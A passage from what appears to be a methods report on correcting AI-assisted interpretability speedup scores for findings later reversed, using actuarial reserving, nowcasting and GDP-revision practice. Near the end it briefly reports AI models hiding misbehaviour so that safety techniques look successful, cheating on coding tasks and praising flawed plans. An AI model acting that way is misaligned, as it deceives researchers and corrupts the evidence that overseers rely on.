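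The chain-ladder method turns this comparison into a projection. Insurers use it to estimate the eventual cost of accidents from the claims received so far, and Schmidt and Zocher (2008), in *The Bornhuetter-Ferguson Principle*, trace the basic idea back to 1934. It assumes that every cohort's count grows by the same factor from one year to the next. Between year 1 and year 2, the total for the two older cohorts grew from 4 + 5 = 9 to 10 + 13 = 23, a factor of 23/9, or about 2.56. Only the 2023 cohort has reached year 3, and its count grew from 10 to 12, a factor of 1.2. The projections are therefore

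2024 cohort: 13 × 1.2 = 15.6 reversals,

2025 cohort: 12 × 23/9 × 1.2 = 36.8 reversals.

The reversal rates become 30%, 31% and 37%, so the apparent improvement is gone, and the newest cohort may even be a little worse.

That last difference is too small to be meaningful. Each first-year reversal in the 2025 cohort adds about three to the projection. Even if the growth factors were exact and reversals were independent, 12 in the first year would be compatible with a total from the low twenties to about 60. The factor of 1.2 also rests on only two reversals, and a third would have raised it to 1.3 and the projection to 40. Findings that share a method tend to be reversed together, which widens the range further.

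The count of reversals can also fall. In the group-multiplication dispute described earlier, a finding that looked reversed in 2024 turned out a year later to be partly right. Insurers' claim totals fall in the same way when they recover money after paying a claim, and the growth factor for that year can then drop below 1. The chain-ladder calculation still works with such a factor, so a laboratory can correct its triangle when a reversal turns out to be wrong.

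### Why delays look shorter than they are

Estimating from the delays of known reversals alone, without the triangle, overstates how early reversals come, because the 2025 cohort, the largest of the three, cannot yet contain a long delay. In the example, 21 of the 37 known reversals came in year 1, 14 in year 2 and two in year 3. This suggests that 57% of reversals come in the first year, which would put the 2025 cohort's total at 12 ÷ 0.57 = 21. The growth factors from the triangle imply that only 1 ÷ (2.56 × 1.2) = 33% come that early.

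For mpox cases, Overton and colleagues corrected this by comparing each delay only with the delays that could have been observed by then. Applied to a reversal that is already known, their formula is

probability of delay *d* = *g*(*d*) ÷ *G*(time since publication),

where *g*(*d*) is the share of all reversals that take exactly *d*, and *G*(*t*) is the share that take no longer than *t*. For a finding published this year, the only observable delay is a short one, so the probability is 1 whatever the true delays are. A recent reversal therefore says nothing about how common long delays are, and the formula gives it no influence on that estimate.

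The known interpretability cases are too few to estimate a distribution of delays. Retractions are the nearest subject with plenty of data, though journals also retract papers for misconduct and can be slow to act. The averages vary enormously:

- about 2.5 years for 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021, according to *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025)
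- eight months for COVID-19 papers, according to *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024)
- about 15 years for a small group of Indian papers from the 1990s, according to *Two Decades of Scientific Misconduct in India* (2024), although 41% of all the retractions in that study came within 12 months

Some of this variation is real, since COVID-19 papers received unusual scrutiny. But those papers were also at most about four years old when the study came out, while the Indian papers had had more than two decades in which to be reversed. Without a correction for truncation, the averages mostly can't be compared.

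Reversal times do seem to have a long tail. In the data for *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (2023), 10% of retractions took more than ten years. The example assumes that no reversals come after year 3. If only 80% came by then, every projection would rise by a quarter, to 15 reversals for the 2023 cohort and 46 for the 2025 cohort. The failure rate would change a lot, but the speedup between the two cohorts would fall only from about 2.3 to 2.2, because both cohorts lose findings.

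### Adding a prior expectation

The chain-ladder method multiplies whatever has come in so far, so a cohort with no reversals yet gets a projection of zero, even if it is a week old. In 1972 Bornhuetter and Ferguson proposed a method for insurers that avoids this. It keeps the reports already received and estimates the rest from a prior expectation:

projected reversals = reported reversals + expected reversals × share not yet reported.

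Suppose the laboratory expects 30% of findings to fail, based on tests of its older work. It would then expect 30 reversals among the 100 findings from 2025. About 33% of reversals come in the first year, so 67% have not yet been reported. Adding these to the 12 already reported gives a projection of 12 + 30 × 0.67, or about 32. This is lower than the chain-ladder estimate of 37 because the 30% prior is lower than the failure rate implied by the first-year count.

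The difference between the methods is greatest when the first-year count is unusual.

| First-year reversals among 100 findings (invented) | Chain-ladder projection | Bornhuetter-Ferguson projection, 30% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 18 | 26 |
| 12 | 37 | 32 |
| 24 | 74 | 44 |

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson result is a weighted average of the chain-ladder projection and the prior. The weight on the chain-ladder projection is the share of reversals already reported. Friedland calls this weight the credibility in the actuarial textbook *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*. In the example, it is 33% after one year and 83% after two, so the prior matters less as the cohort ages.

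Actuaries favour the method when they have little history, such as when an insurer enters a new line of business. AI-assisted interpretability has similarly little history. The method is also less distorted by a burst of reversals caused by one influential paper. But *On the impact of outliers in loss reserving* (2022) notes that actuaries often take the share not yet reported from chain-ladder factors, so an unusual year can still distort the result.

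The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method has a weakness when used for speedup estimates. The correction is meant to find out whether AI-assisted findings fail more often, but a prior based on older findings assumes that they don't. If 60% of the 2025 findings were going to fail, about 20 reversals would appear in the first year. The chain-ladder method would then project 60 reversals in total, while Bornhuetter-Ferguson with a 30% prior would project only 40. In an insurance example from Friedland, claims rise from 70% of premiums to 100% over five years while the actuary's prior stays at 70%. Bornhuetter-Ferguson then estimates about $439,000 of unreported claims, when the true amount is $602,000.

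The Benktander method is a compromise that applies the formula twice, using the first answer as the prior for the second. In Friedland's example, this reduces the shortfall from $163,000 to $29,000. The next table compares the 2025 cohort with the 2023 cohort, which has 28 findings left after its 12 reversals. The table counts every finding without a projected reversal as sound, which overstates the number of sound findings if some unsound ones are never tested.

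| Method | Projected reversals, 2025 | Findings left, 2025 | Corrected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known reversals only | 12 | 88 | 3.1 |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson, 30% prior | 32 | 68 | 2.4 |
| Benktander | 34 | 66 | 2.4 |
| Chain-ladder | 37 | 63 | 2.3 |

The raw speedup is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. All three projections are close to this value. Only the estimate that subtracts known reversals without allowing for delay is far from it.

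A margin of error calculated from the triangle can be badly misleading if the prior is wrong. In simulations of insurance claims, *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (Van Oirbeek and Verdonck, 2026) found that with a correct prior, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson interval was about half as wide as the chain-ladder one and contained the true value nearly as often. But when the prior was off by 20%, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson interval contained the true value 25 to 50 percentage points less often, so a 95% interval would contain it perhaps 45% to 70% of the time. Collecting more data of the same kind did not fix this.

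A prior of 36% instead of 30% is an error of 20%. The earlier comparison sets gave failure rates from 17.5% to 47.5% for the same laboratory. Using those two rates as priors gives projections of 24 and 44 reversals for the 2025 cohort, and this range represents the uncertainty better than an interval around 32. Schmidt and Zocher likewise recommend running several versions of the method side by side. Bornhuetter-Ferguson is probably the best default for the newest cohort. If the chain-ladder projection is higher than the Bornhuetter-Ferguson projection for several cohorts in a row, the laboratory should suspect its prior.

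### Findings that nobody tests

Swedish deaths eventually reached the register, apart from a few errors. Many findings never get a test, and a false finding that nobody tests produces no reversal however long one waits. The number of reversals that other researchers report is

reversals = findings × share tested × failure rate among those tested.

The methods above project how many reversals will eventually be reported. In the example, 37 estimates the number of false findings only if other researchers test them all. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (Stoner, Economou and Halliday, 2020) uses one correction for delayed reports and another for cases that are never reported.

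Some estimates stay correct when a constant share of reports is missing. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many people each infected person goes on to infect. If the health system always detects half of all infections, the half cancels and the estimate is still correct. Speedup estimates depend on survival rates, so missing tests hide part of any difference between cohorts, even if they are equally common in both. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 30% to 60% and researchers test half of each cohort. Reported reversals rise from 15% to 30% of findings, so the apparent survival ratio is 70 ÷ 85 = 0.82, while the true ratio is 40 ÷ 70 = 0.57.

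The error is worse if the share tested changes, as it did during the mpox outbreak. At first, health workers interviewed nearly every patient and recorded when symptoms began. As cases rose, the interviews became optional, and the share of cases with a recorded date fell from over 90% before June 2022 to around 50% by mid-July. The curve of cases by symptom date started to flatten while the outbreak was probably still growing. The nowcast by Overton and colleagues did not correct for the falling share, and it first overestimated the data and then, after the share had stabilized, underestimated them.

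AI could produce the same effect in interpretability by increasing the number of findings but not the capacity to test them. Suppose researchers can test 20 findings from each cohort in its first year, and 30% of findings are false. They would report about six reversals in that year, which is 12% of the cohort if the laboratory published 50 findings and 4% if it published 150. The reversal rate is two-thirds lower in the larger cohort, even though the same share of its findings is false.

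The chain-ladder method preserves this error. Suppose researchers tested the remaining 30 findings from the smaller cohort, and its reported reversals rose from 6 to 15, which is all of its false findings. Applying the same growth factor of 2.5 to the larger cohort's 6 reported reversals projects 15, but that cohort contains 45 false findings. The corrected speedup would then be 135 ÷ 35 = 3.9, when the true value is 3. Bornhuetter-Ferguson with a correct prior of 30% projects 6 + 45 × 0.6 = 33 reversals, which is closer but still 12 too few.

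So a fall in first-year reversals is not good evidence that AI-assisted findings are more reliable unless the number of tests is also known.

### Recording tests as well as reversals

The dilution disappears if the laboratory also counts successful tests. In each cohort, researchers tested 20 findings and six failed, so the failure rate among tested findings is 30%. This estimate needs no growth factors because it doesn't depend on how many findings are still untested.

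The estimate depends on which tests get recorded, and tests that confirm a finding are less likely to lead to papers. Refutations may also take longer to report, because a careful researcher will check a negative result again before announcing it. Both problems are smaller if researchers register each test when they start it and record the outcome whatever it is. The laboratory can then apply the reporting triangle to tests in progress. Each row has a known number of tests, and nearly all of them should eventually produce a result.

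Even with a complete record, the tested findings may not be typical. Suppose a fifth of each cohort looks doubtful, and 60% of the doubtful findings are false, compared with 22.5% of the others, so that 30% are false overall. Researchers run 20 tests per cohort and test the doubtful findings first. In the cohort of 50, they test all ten doubtful findings and ten others, and about eight fail, or 41%. In the cohort of 150, they test only doubtful findings, of which there are 30, and 12 fail, or 60%. Although the two cohorts are of equal quality, reversals as a share of all findings fall by about half, from about 16% to 8%, while the failure rate among tested findings rises by about half.

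### Testing a random sample

The laboratory can remove this bias by drawing a random sample from each cohort soon after publication and paying for tests of every finding in the sample, preferably by people who did not produce the findings. It can then estimate the failure rate of the whole cohort within months, without waiting for outsiders to take an interest.

Random sampling also loses little precision as output grows, because precision depends mainly on the number of tests. With 20 tests and a failure rate of 30%, the margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points for a cohort of 50 findings and 19 for a cohort of 150, even though the share tested falls from 40% to 13%. A laboratory that triples its output therefore doesn't have to triple its testing to estimate its failure rate with similar precision, though a margin of 19 points is already wide.

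If the laboratory chooses findings to test purely at random, most of the tests will be of findings that few people care about. It can give important or doubtful findings a higher chance of selection, as long as it records each finding's chance and corrects for it in the estimate. In the cohort of 150, it might test ten of the 30 doubtful findings and ten of the 120 others. If six of the doubtful ones and two of the others fail, the estimated number of false findings is 30 × 0.6 + 120 × 0.2 = 42, or 28% of the cohort. Without the correction, the estimate would be 40%, the failure rate across all 20 tests.

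Some of the chosen findings will be hard to test, but replacing them with easier ones would be a mistake. If six of 20 fail, ten hold up and four can't be tested, the failure rate in the sample is between 30% and 50%. Dropping the four gives 37.5%, which assumes they fail as often as the rest, but findings with missing code or vague claims may well fail more often.

Even a perfect sample measures only failures that current tests can detect. Some types of saliency map, for example, looked sound until researchers tried them on networks with random weights. The laboratory should therefore keep updating the triangle alongside the sample. The sample's failure rate is also the best available prior for the next cohort, as long as the new findings are similar in kind and produced in much the same way.

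### Delays that change

Both projection methods require a stable pattern of delays, but delays can change quickly. Sweden reported about 30% of its deaths from 2 April 2020 within two working days, but only about 10% of those from 18 May, probably because a larger share of the later deaths were in elderly care, where reporting was slower. Applying April's pattern to ten early reports in May would have given an estimate of 33 deaths instead of 100.

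A change in the mix of findings can have the same effect. In one of Friedland's examples, an insurer reports 77% of private car claims within 12 months but only 59% of commercial ones, and its commercial business starts growing by 30% a year. The chain-ladder method then underestimates the claims still to come, and so does Bornhuetter-Ferguson with an unchanged prior. AI is likely to change the mix in interpretability by making feature labels especially easy to produce. Suppose half of the reversals of feature labels come in the first year, but only a fifth of those for circuit explanations. If the two kinds contribute equally to the eventual reversals, 35% come in the first year. If labels contribute 90%, the first-year share rises to 47%, and the growth factor from the old mix overestimates the total by about a third. Separate triangles for the two kinds would avoid this, but each would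 contain even fewer reversals.

Epidemiologists have several ways to let the pattern of reporting delays change over time. They can estimate it from recent data only, but Stoner and colleagues warn that a long window blurs sudden changes. When English laboratories added a day of processing to mpox tests, Overton and colleagues added a day to the older records too, so that they matched current practice. The most flexible option is a model like that of Lison and colleagues, which lets delays depend on both the date of the event and the date of the report. Applied to research findings, such a model would distinguish the effect of a cohort being easier to test from the effect of a year in which everyone tests more, but it would need far more reversals than interpretability has.

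### Whether AI replicators shorten the wait

AI agents can deliver verdicts quickly, as they did in the ICML challenge, but some of those verdicts were unreliable. Agents probably shorten the delay for claims with working code and an obvious test. There is less reason to expect this for claims whose flaws show up only when somebody invents a new kind of test.

Faster testing would at first make the nowcast less accurate. Suppose agents speed up testing in 2026, so that 80% of reversals come in the first year instead of 33%. In a cohort of 100 findings with the usual failure rate of 30%, 24 of the 30 eventual reversals would come by the end of that year. With the old growth factors, the chain-ladder method would project a total of 74 reversals and Bornhuetter-Ferguson 44. AI-assisted research would appear to have become much less reliable, although only the speed of testing had changed.

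The older cohorts would help distinguish faster testing from a fall in quality. Faster testing should make reversals of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 findings jump in the same year, while a fall in quality would affect only the new findings. A log of tests would settle the question more directly because it would record how many findings the agents had checked.

Agents may be most useful when combined with human tests of a random sample. Suppose an agent checks all 150 findings in a cohort, passing 105 and failing 45, and people then test 14 of the passes and six of the failures, chosen at random. The laboratory uses the human tests to estimate the share of false findings in each group, then averages the two shares, weighted by group size. If 20% of the passes and 60% of the failures are really false, the margin of error is about 18 points, hardly better than the 19 from 20 human tests alone. With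 a more accurate agent, for which these shares are 5% and 90%, the margin falls to about 10 points.

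## Publishing a provisional score and revising it

A laboratory that waited for every test before estimating its speedup would publish the estimate years late. Statistical offices have the same problem with economic output because some of their data take years to arrive. They publish an early estimate, announce when they will revise it, and study how much their past estimates changed after revision. A laboratory could do the same with a speedup score.

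### The first estimate of GDP

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about 30 days after the quarter ends. A second estimate follows at 60 days and a third at 90. BEA then updates the figures every autumn and does a comprehensive update about every five years, when the most complete data become available.

Between 2000 and 2024, the first and third estimates of quarterly growth differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points. The first and latest estimates differ by more, an average of 1.2 points (BEA, 2023), which is a lot for an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year. This is partly because comprehensive updates also change how BEA measures the economy. During these updates, BEA recalculates some annual figures as far back as 1929 (BEA, 2016).

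BEA keeps its early annual estimates "locked away" until the scheduled annual update, even when better data come in sooner (BEA 2024). A publisher that follows such a calendar can't choose a convenient moment to revise.

Nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so BEA (2021) judges its estimates by how much they change as more and better data arrive. Nobody can observe the true number of sound findings either, because some false findings will pass every existing test. But a laboratory can treat the estimate made on a chosen date, such as three years after publication, as settled and judge earlier estimates against it.

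### What a vintage preserves

Each published version of an estimate is called a vintage. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, assembled quarterly vintages of the main US economic statistics going back to November 1965 and called the collection a real-time data set. The August 1968 vintage, for example, contains exactly the figures an economist could have looked up on 15 August 1968.

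With such a collection, one can check what a forecast or decision would have looked like with the data available at the time. Croushore and Stark cite a 1991 study by Diebold and Rudebusch, which found that an index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much less accurately in real time than it seemed to with revised data.

Croushore and Stark spent years rebuilding old vintages. They had to search old publications, which did not always give a revision's release date. A laboratory can avoid most of this work by saving a copy on the day it publishes. The copy should include the score, the list of findings and the test status of each, because the score alone would not show what the laboratory knew at the time.

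### News and noise

A first estimate can be sound and still need a large revision. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, studied estimates of US gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, for 1976 to 1982. If an early estimate showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would be between −2.8% and +2.8%. Even so, they found that the early estimates were about as good as the available information allowed.

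At one extreme, a revision is *news* if the first estimate already used all the available information, so that only new information could change it. At the other, it is *noise* if the first estimate was the later value plus a measurement error. In the noise case, an unusually high first estimate probably contains a positive error, so one can predict that it will be revised down.

Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000), in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, test for news with a regression, where the revision is the later value minus the first estimate:

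revision = *α* + *β* × first estimate + error.

If revisions are news, *α* and *β* are both zero. If *β* is zero but *α* is not, the first estimates are too high or too low by the same amount on average. A negative *β* means that high first estimates tend to come down and low ones tend to go up. The test for noise puts the later value on the right-hand side instead:

revision = *γ* + *δ* × later value + error.

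*δ* is zero if revisions are pure noise, because the measurement error is unrelated to the true value, and positive if they are news, because the new information becomes part of the later value. Real revisions can be a mixture of the two and fail both tests. They can also pass both in a small sample, which only means that there is too little data.

Mankiw and Shapiro also compared how much growth varied from quarter to quarter in successive estimates. A good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts, so the variation should increase with revision if revisions are news and decrease if they are noise. The standard deviation of real GNP growth rose from 3.8 points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, which is consistent with revisions being news.

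Faust and colleagues found that the first estimate explained only 2% of the variation in later US revisions but 62% in Italy, and that revisions in Japan and the United Kingdom were also highly predictable. They then corrected each country's first estimates using a regression on the data available at the time. The corrected estimates were closer to the final figures in every country they tried except the United States.

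### A score that keeps falling

The regression for news is the more useful one for a speedup score. If revisions are predictably downward, the laboratory should have published a lower number to begin with.

Suppose a laboratory has enough settled scores to estimate *α* = 0.3 and *β* = −0.3. A first score of 3 then has an expected revision of 0.3 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.6, so the laboratory should publish 2.4. A first score of 1 has an expected revision of zero and needs no correction. This pattern could arise if agents wrote large batches of feature labels in the quarters with the most findings, and most of those labels later failed.

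A laboratory that publishes the raw speedup as its score assumes a survival ratio of 1. If the true ratio is 0.75, the score will fall by a quarter on average as tests come in. Subtracting only the known reversals can make the fall larger, because it leaves out the late reversals discussed earlier.

Predictable downward revisions also distort the trend. Suppose the true speedup is 2 in each of three years, but each year's score starts at 2.6 and is revised to 2.3 after one year and 2 after two. Someone who looks up all three scores today will see 2, 2.3 and 2.6, which looks like steady acceleration. Comparing first estimates with first estimates avoids this, but is possible only if the laboratory has kept them.

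William Nordhaus, whose work Mankiw and Shapiro cite, found that forecasters in many fields correct their errors only gradually, so one downward revision tends to be followed by another. A laboratory can test whether its own revisions follow this pattern by regressing each revision on the previous one.

All these tests need past scores that have settled. If scores are published quarterly and settle after three years, collecting ten settled scores takes more than five years. Faust and colleagues waited 20 quarters before their first correction. A laboratory can get a rough answer sooner by working out what it would have published for past quarters, using only the test results reported by then. But most of those quarters will be from before AI did much of the work, so the answer may not apply to current scores.

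### Revised facts and revised methods

Croushore and Stark (2002), in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?*, distinguish information-based revisions, which come from new data, from structural revisions, which come from a new way of calculating. For nearly all the US series they tested, revisions in the first year looked like news. Later revisions, which included more changes of method, were a mixture they could not easily characterize.

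A change of method can overturn a conclusion. In 1996 BEA changed how it weights the prices of different goods, which mattered most for computers. Largely because of this change, estimated growth in business investment in the early 1990s fell from 5.7% a year to 2.7%. Croushore and Stark also repeated a well-known 1978 test by the economist Robert Hall, who had found that only the previous quarter's consumer spending helps to predict the current quarter's. The result held in the 1977 vintage and in later vintages until the weighting changed, but it failed in the 1998 vintage for the same quarters.

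METR's time horizon for AI models also changed after publication for the same kind of reason. It measures capability, not research speedup, but people likewise use it to follow a trend. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve for each model showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

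Until March 2026, the fitting procedure contained a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the model's horizon. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). The models' attempts at the tasks did not change, so the revision was only to the method.

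An error that inflates recent values more than old ones also inflates the ratio between them. If a recent horizon is four times an older one, and the correction reduces only the recent one by 20%, the ratio falls to 3.2. A rule that is lenient only towards AI-assisted findings would inflate a speedup score in the same way.

METR handled the correction well in most respects. Its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has a dated list of updates and links to the data and code. The entry for 3 March is a single sentence without the old and new values, but METR's post later that month compares them for every model. METR also kept its earlier series available when it introduced a larger set of tasks in January. That change added new evidence as well as changing the measure. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the upper end of the interval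 for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR (2026).

The March post also tried other reasonable methods on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of just under 12 hours after the fix. Fitting different curves reduced this estimate by up to 35%, and using only the tasks that METR has not made public reduced it by 40%. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might take off another 25% to 40%, though the post describes this figure as very uncertain. These results are within METR's interval, which typically extends a factor of two in each direction, but nearly all are lower than the published value. If a publisher knows that most plausible changes to its method would lower its central estimate, that estimate is probably too high.

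### A release and its revisions

Each release of a speedup score should contain:

- the number of findings in both cohorts and the raw speedup
- the survival rate assumed for each cohort, and where it came from
- the corrected speedup, with an interval and the probability that the interval contains the settled value
- the dates of the next revisions

The laboratory freezes a copy of all this and revises the published score only on the announced dates, such as one year and three years after the first release. It should correct clear mistakes sooner. METR fixed its penalty 11 days after publishing the first value for Opus 4.6, and leaving a known error in place until a scheduled date would have been worse. The old number stays in the frozen copy after either kind of revision.

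For every revision, the laboratory should log each reason and how much it changed the score. It should record new test results and late reversals as changes of fact, and a different definition of "held up" or a new way to project missing reversals as a change of method. If a revision includes both kinds of change, the laboratory should calculate the score first with the new facts and the old method, and then with the new facts and the new method.

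In this invented example, a team has 60 new findings and a baseline of 20, of which 12 are sound, as in the earlier worked example. Nobody has tested the new findings at the first release, so the team assumes a survival ratio of 0.75, the middle of the range suggested by the checks on AI-produced work. That ratio would make 45% of the new findings sound. The team gives this assumption the weight of 20 imaginary tests. The scores have two decimals so that the revisions add up.

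| Release | New findings | Raw speedup | Sound, new | Sound, baseline | Corrected speedup | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 3 | 27 (assumed) | 12 | 2.25 | 1.4 to 3.1 |
| 12 months | 60 | 3 | 25 (estimated) | 12 | 2.08 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| 36 months, original method | 60 | 3 | 22 | 11 | 2.00 | settled |
| 36 months, new rule on duplicates | 56 | 2.8 | 18 | 11 | 1.64 | settled |

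During the first year, other researchers test a random sample of 20 of the 60 new findings, and eight hold up. Combined with the original assumption, this result suggests that 17 of the other 40 are sound, which makes 25 in all. By the end of the third year, researchers have tested the remaining 40, and 22 of the 60 findings have held up.

The log for the third release records three changes to the score. New tests lowered it by 0.25. A late reversal of a baseline finding raised it by 0.17, because the old cohort turned out to be worse than previously thought. The team also stopped counting findings that the same AI system had produced twice from the same data, and removing four of these lowered the score by 0.36. This rule change affected the score more than two years of testing did. Someone who saw only the first and last scores could easily have concluded that a large share of the findings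 had failed.

The team should judge its intervals against 2.00, the settled value under the original method, because the first interval was not meant to cover a later change of rules. Both intervals contain 2.00, but they are somewhat too narrow because the team treated the 12 sound baseline findings as certain.

One success is little evidence that 80% intervals are the right width. Of ten settled scores, about eight should have been inside their intervals. If only five were, the intervals are probably too narrow, because five or fewer would occur only about 3% of the time if each score had an independent 80% chance. Scores that share a baseline tend to miss together, so the evidence is weaker than that 3% implies. If all five misses settled below their intervals, the scores had been too high, and widening the intervals would only hide this.

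A laboratory could also pass the check by publishing uselessly wide intervals. A standard way to prevent this is to score each interval by its width, plus a penalty if the settled value falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the settled value and the nearest end. Lower scores are better. The first interval in the example scores 1.7, its width. An interval from 2.1 to 2.5 would have scored 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.4, which is slightly better despite the miss. If the settled value had been 1.8, this narrower interval would have scored 3.4.

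### Continuous reviewing

The reliability of a revised score depends on the test results used to revise it. Lan and colleagues propose collecting such results through "continuous reviewing", in which researchers would use a shared platform to keep examining interpretability papers after publication. They could post replications, partial results and criticisms at any time. Public profiles would give them credit for work that rarely leads to a paper, which might encourage them to report that a finding held up.

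The most useful part for a speedup score is a record of what each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, software would mark the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. For example, when sparse autoencoders produced interpretable-looking features in random networks, the record could have listed the labels whose only support was that the features looked interpretable, so the laboratory would know which findings to test again.

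Revisions based on the platform would have the same weakness as those based on published reversals unless the platform also recorded the tests that findings passed. Lan and colleagues also want to estimate the probability that each claim is valid, but they intend these estimates as suggestions for people to verify.

The platform doesn't have a community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues say any auditing system should be tested in practice before people trust it. For now, a laboratory should base its revisions on tests of its own random sample. It can add results from outside groups such as Second Look Research, noting how each finding was chosen for testing. If continuous reviewing catches on, the laboratory can collect results as they arrive and still revise on the announced dates.

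### Headlines and convenient assumptions

Readers may remember the first number and never see the revisions. They may also ignore the interval around it. METR publishes very wide intervals, yet one of the main researchers on the time-horizon work wrote in January that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

A revision calendar won't help people who only ever see the first number, which is a strong reason to make that number as unbiased as possible. If scores usually fall when revised, these readers will consistently believe in too large a speedup, whereas unpredictable revisions would mislead them upwards about as often as downwards. The laboratory should announce the corrected speedup and its interval in one sentence, and leave the raw speedup for the table. It could also begin each announcement with what happened to last year's score, so that anyone reporting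 the new number at least sees the revision.

Waiting longer before the first release is less obviously helpful. When Faust and colleagues did their study, the United Kingdom and the United States both published their first GDP figures within about a month, compared with a G7 average of 56 days. Yet British revisions were highly predictable while American revisions were hardly predictable at all, so speed alone does not explain the difference.

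A more serious worry is that the laboratory chooses its own assumptions, such as the comparison set, which alone moved the corrected speedup between 1.5 and 2.3 in the earlier example. Official statistics may also be subject to this kind of pressure. Faust and colleagues found that the last growth figure before a national election in Japan was about one percentage point more optimistic, at an annual rate, than in other quarters. That doesn't prove anyone adjusted the figures, and they found no such effect in the other countries.

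The laboratory can limit its freedom in setting the score by publishing its survival rates and counting rules before it counts the quarter's findings, or by letting an outside group set them. It should also show the score under a few other plausible assumptions. If the inputs are public, a reader who thinks the survival ratio is 0.5 can adjust a raw speedup of 3 to 1.5. After enough releases, outsiders can check whether scores published just before a product launch or a funding round are later revised down more than others, as Faust and colleagues did for elections.

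Mankiw and Shapiro's comparison suggests caution about requiring a fixed formula with no room for judgement. BEA staff meet to adjust their estimates before release, and the revisions look like news. Early figures for the US money supply looked more like noise, which Mankiw and Shapiro think may be because the Federal Reserve, which both measures and controls the money supply, was reluctant to use discretion. A formula would also have trouble with a quarter in which a laboratory switches to a new agent, since the old survival rate may no longer apply. It is probably best to publish the formula's result beside the adjusted score and give a reason for the difference. If the adjusted scores later turn out to be further from the settled values than the formula's results, the laboratory should go back to the formula.

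## What follows if safety research seems faster than it is

An inflated speedup estimate is most harmful when people use it to judge whether safety research is keeping up with the models it is supposed to make safe. That judgement compares the speedup of safety research with the speedup of capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks. If only the safety estimate is too high, the ratio of the safety speedup to the capabilities speedup is too high by the same factor.

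### Safety speedup over capabilities speedup

The simplest comparison is a ratio:

relative speedup = safety speedup ÷ capabilities speedup.

If the safety speedup divided by the capabilities speedup is above 1, safety research has accelerated more. In an invented example, a laboratory's raw counts give a speedup of 3 for safety and 2 for capabilities, so the ratio is 1.5. After correction for results that won't replicate, the speedups are 2 and 1.9, and the ratio falls to about 1.05. Safety's lead nearly disappears because its survival ratio (the corrected speedup divided by the raw one) is 0.67, and that of capabilities is 0.95. If both survival ratios had been 0.67, the ratio between the speedups would have stayed at 1.5.

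The correction for capabilities is probably smaller, because a new training method either raises a model's score on a fixed test or doesn't, and researchers often find out quickly. Joe Carlsmith calls such fields "number go up" domains in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research (research on making AI systems act as intended). Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. For instance, a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety technique look successful, and most interpretability claims have no score until somebody devises a test.

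For AI-assisted interpretability findings, the checks described earlier suggested a survival ratio between 0.5 and 1. That range would put the corrected ratio in the example between 0.8 and 1.6, so safety research could be falling behind or pulling ahead. It falls behind if its survival ratio is below 1.9 ÷ 3 = 0.63.

Even at a ratio of 1, the backlog of unsolved safety problems can grow faster than before. Suppose new models used to create ten safety problems a year and researchers solved eight of them. If both rates double, researchers solve 16 out of 20, and the backlog grows by four problems a year instead of two.

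Staffing also affects the comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, through new hires and transfers from other work. If output per workweek had also doubled, total output would have risen about 3.5-fold. Whether safety is keeping up depends on this total speedup, while the speedup per researcher measures how much AI helps. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic describes the progress of the company's models as a whole, so dividing a per-researcher safety speedup by it would compare individual productivity with total progress.

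### Capabilities scores change too

Capabilities results are less settled than this contrast suggests. METR's corrected curve fit, for example, cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Chan and colleagues warn that benchmark questions taken from public sources can leak into training data and make models look more capable than they are. They also point out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all Anthropic's cyber evaluations, and a test at its ceiling can't show further progress. The problem may be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

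Agents can produce false capabilities results as well. Carlsmith notes that models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that capabilities research depends on, and that they may praise a researcher's flawed plan for building better AI.

These errors can push the ratio in either direction. Leaked questions inflate the capabilities speedup if newer models have seen more of them, which makes safety research look slower by comparison. A benchmark at its ceiling understates the capabilities speedup and has the opposite effect. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the capabilities estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included unreleased internal models. With a corrected safety speedup of 2, that revision alone would lower the ratio from 1.18 to 1.05.

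However, these two revisions are fairly small, at most 20% and about 12%, while the survival ratio for AI-assisted interpretability is uncertain by a factor of two. The raw ratio therefore probably still favours safety, but a laboratory should correct both speedups and not assume that the capabilities figure is final.

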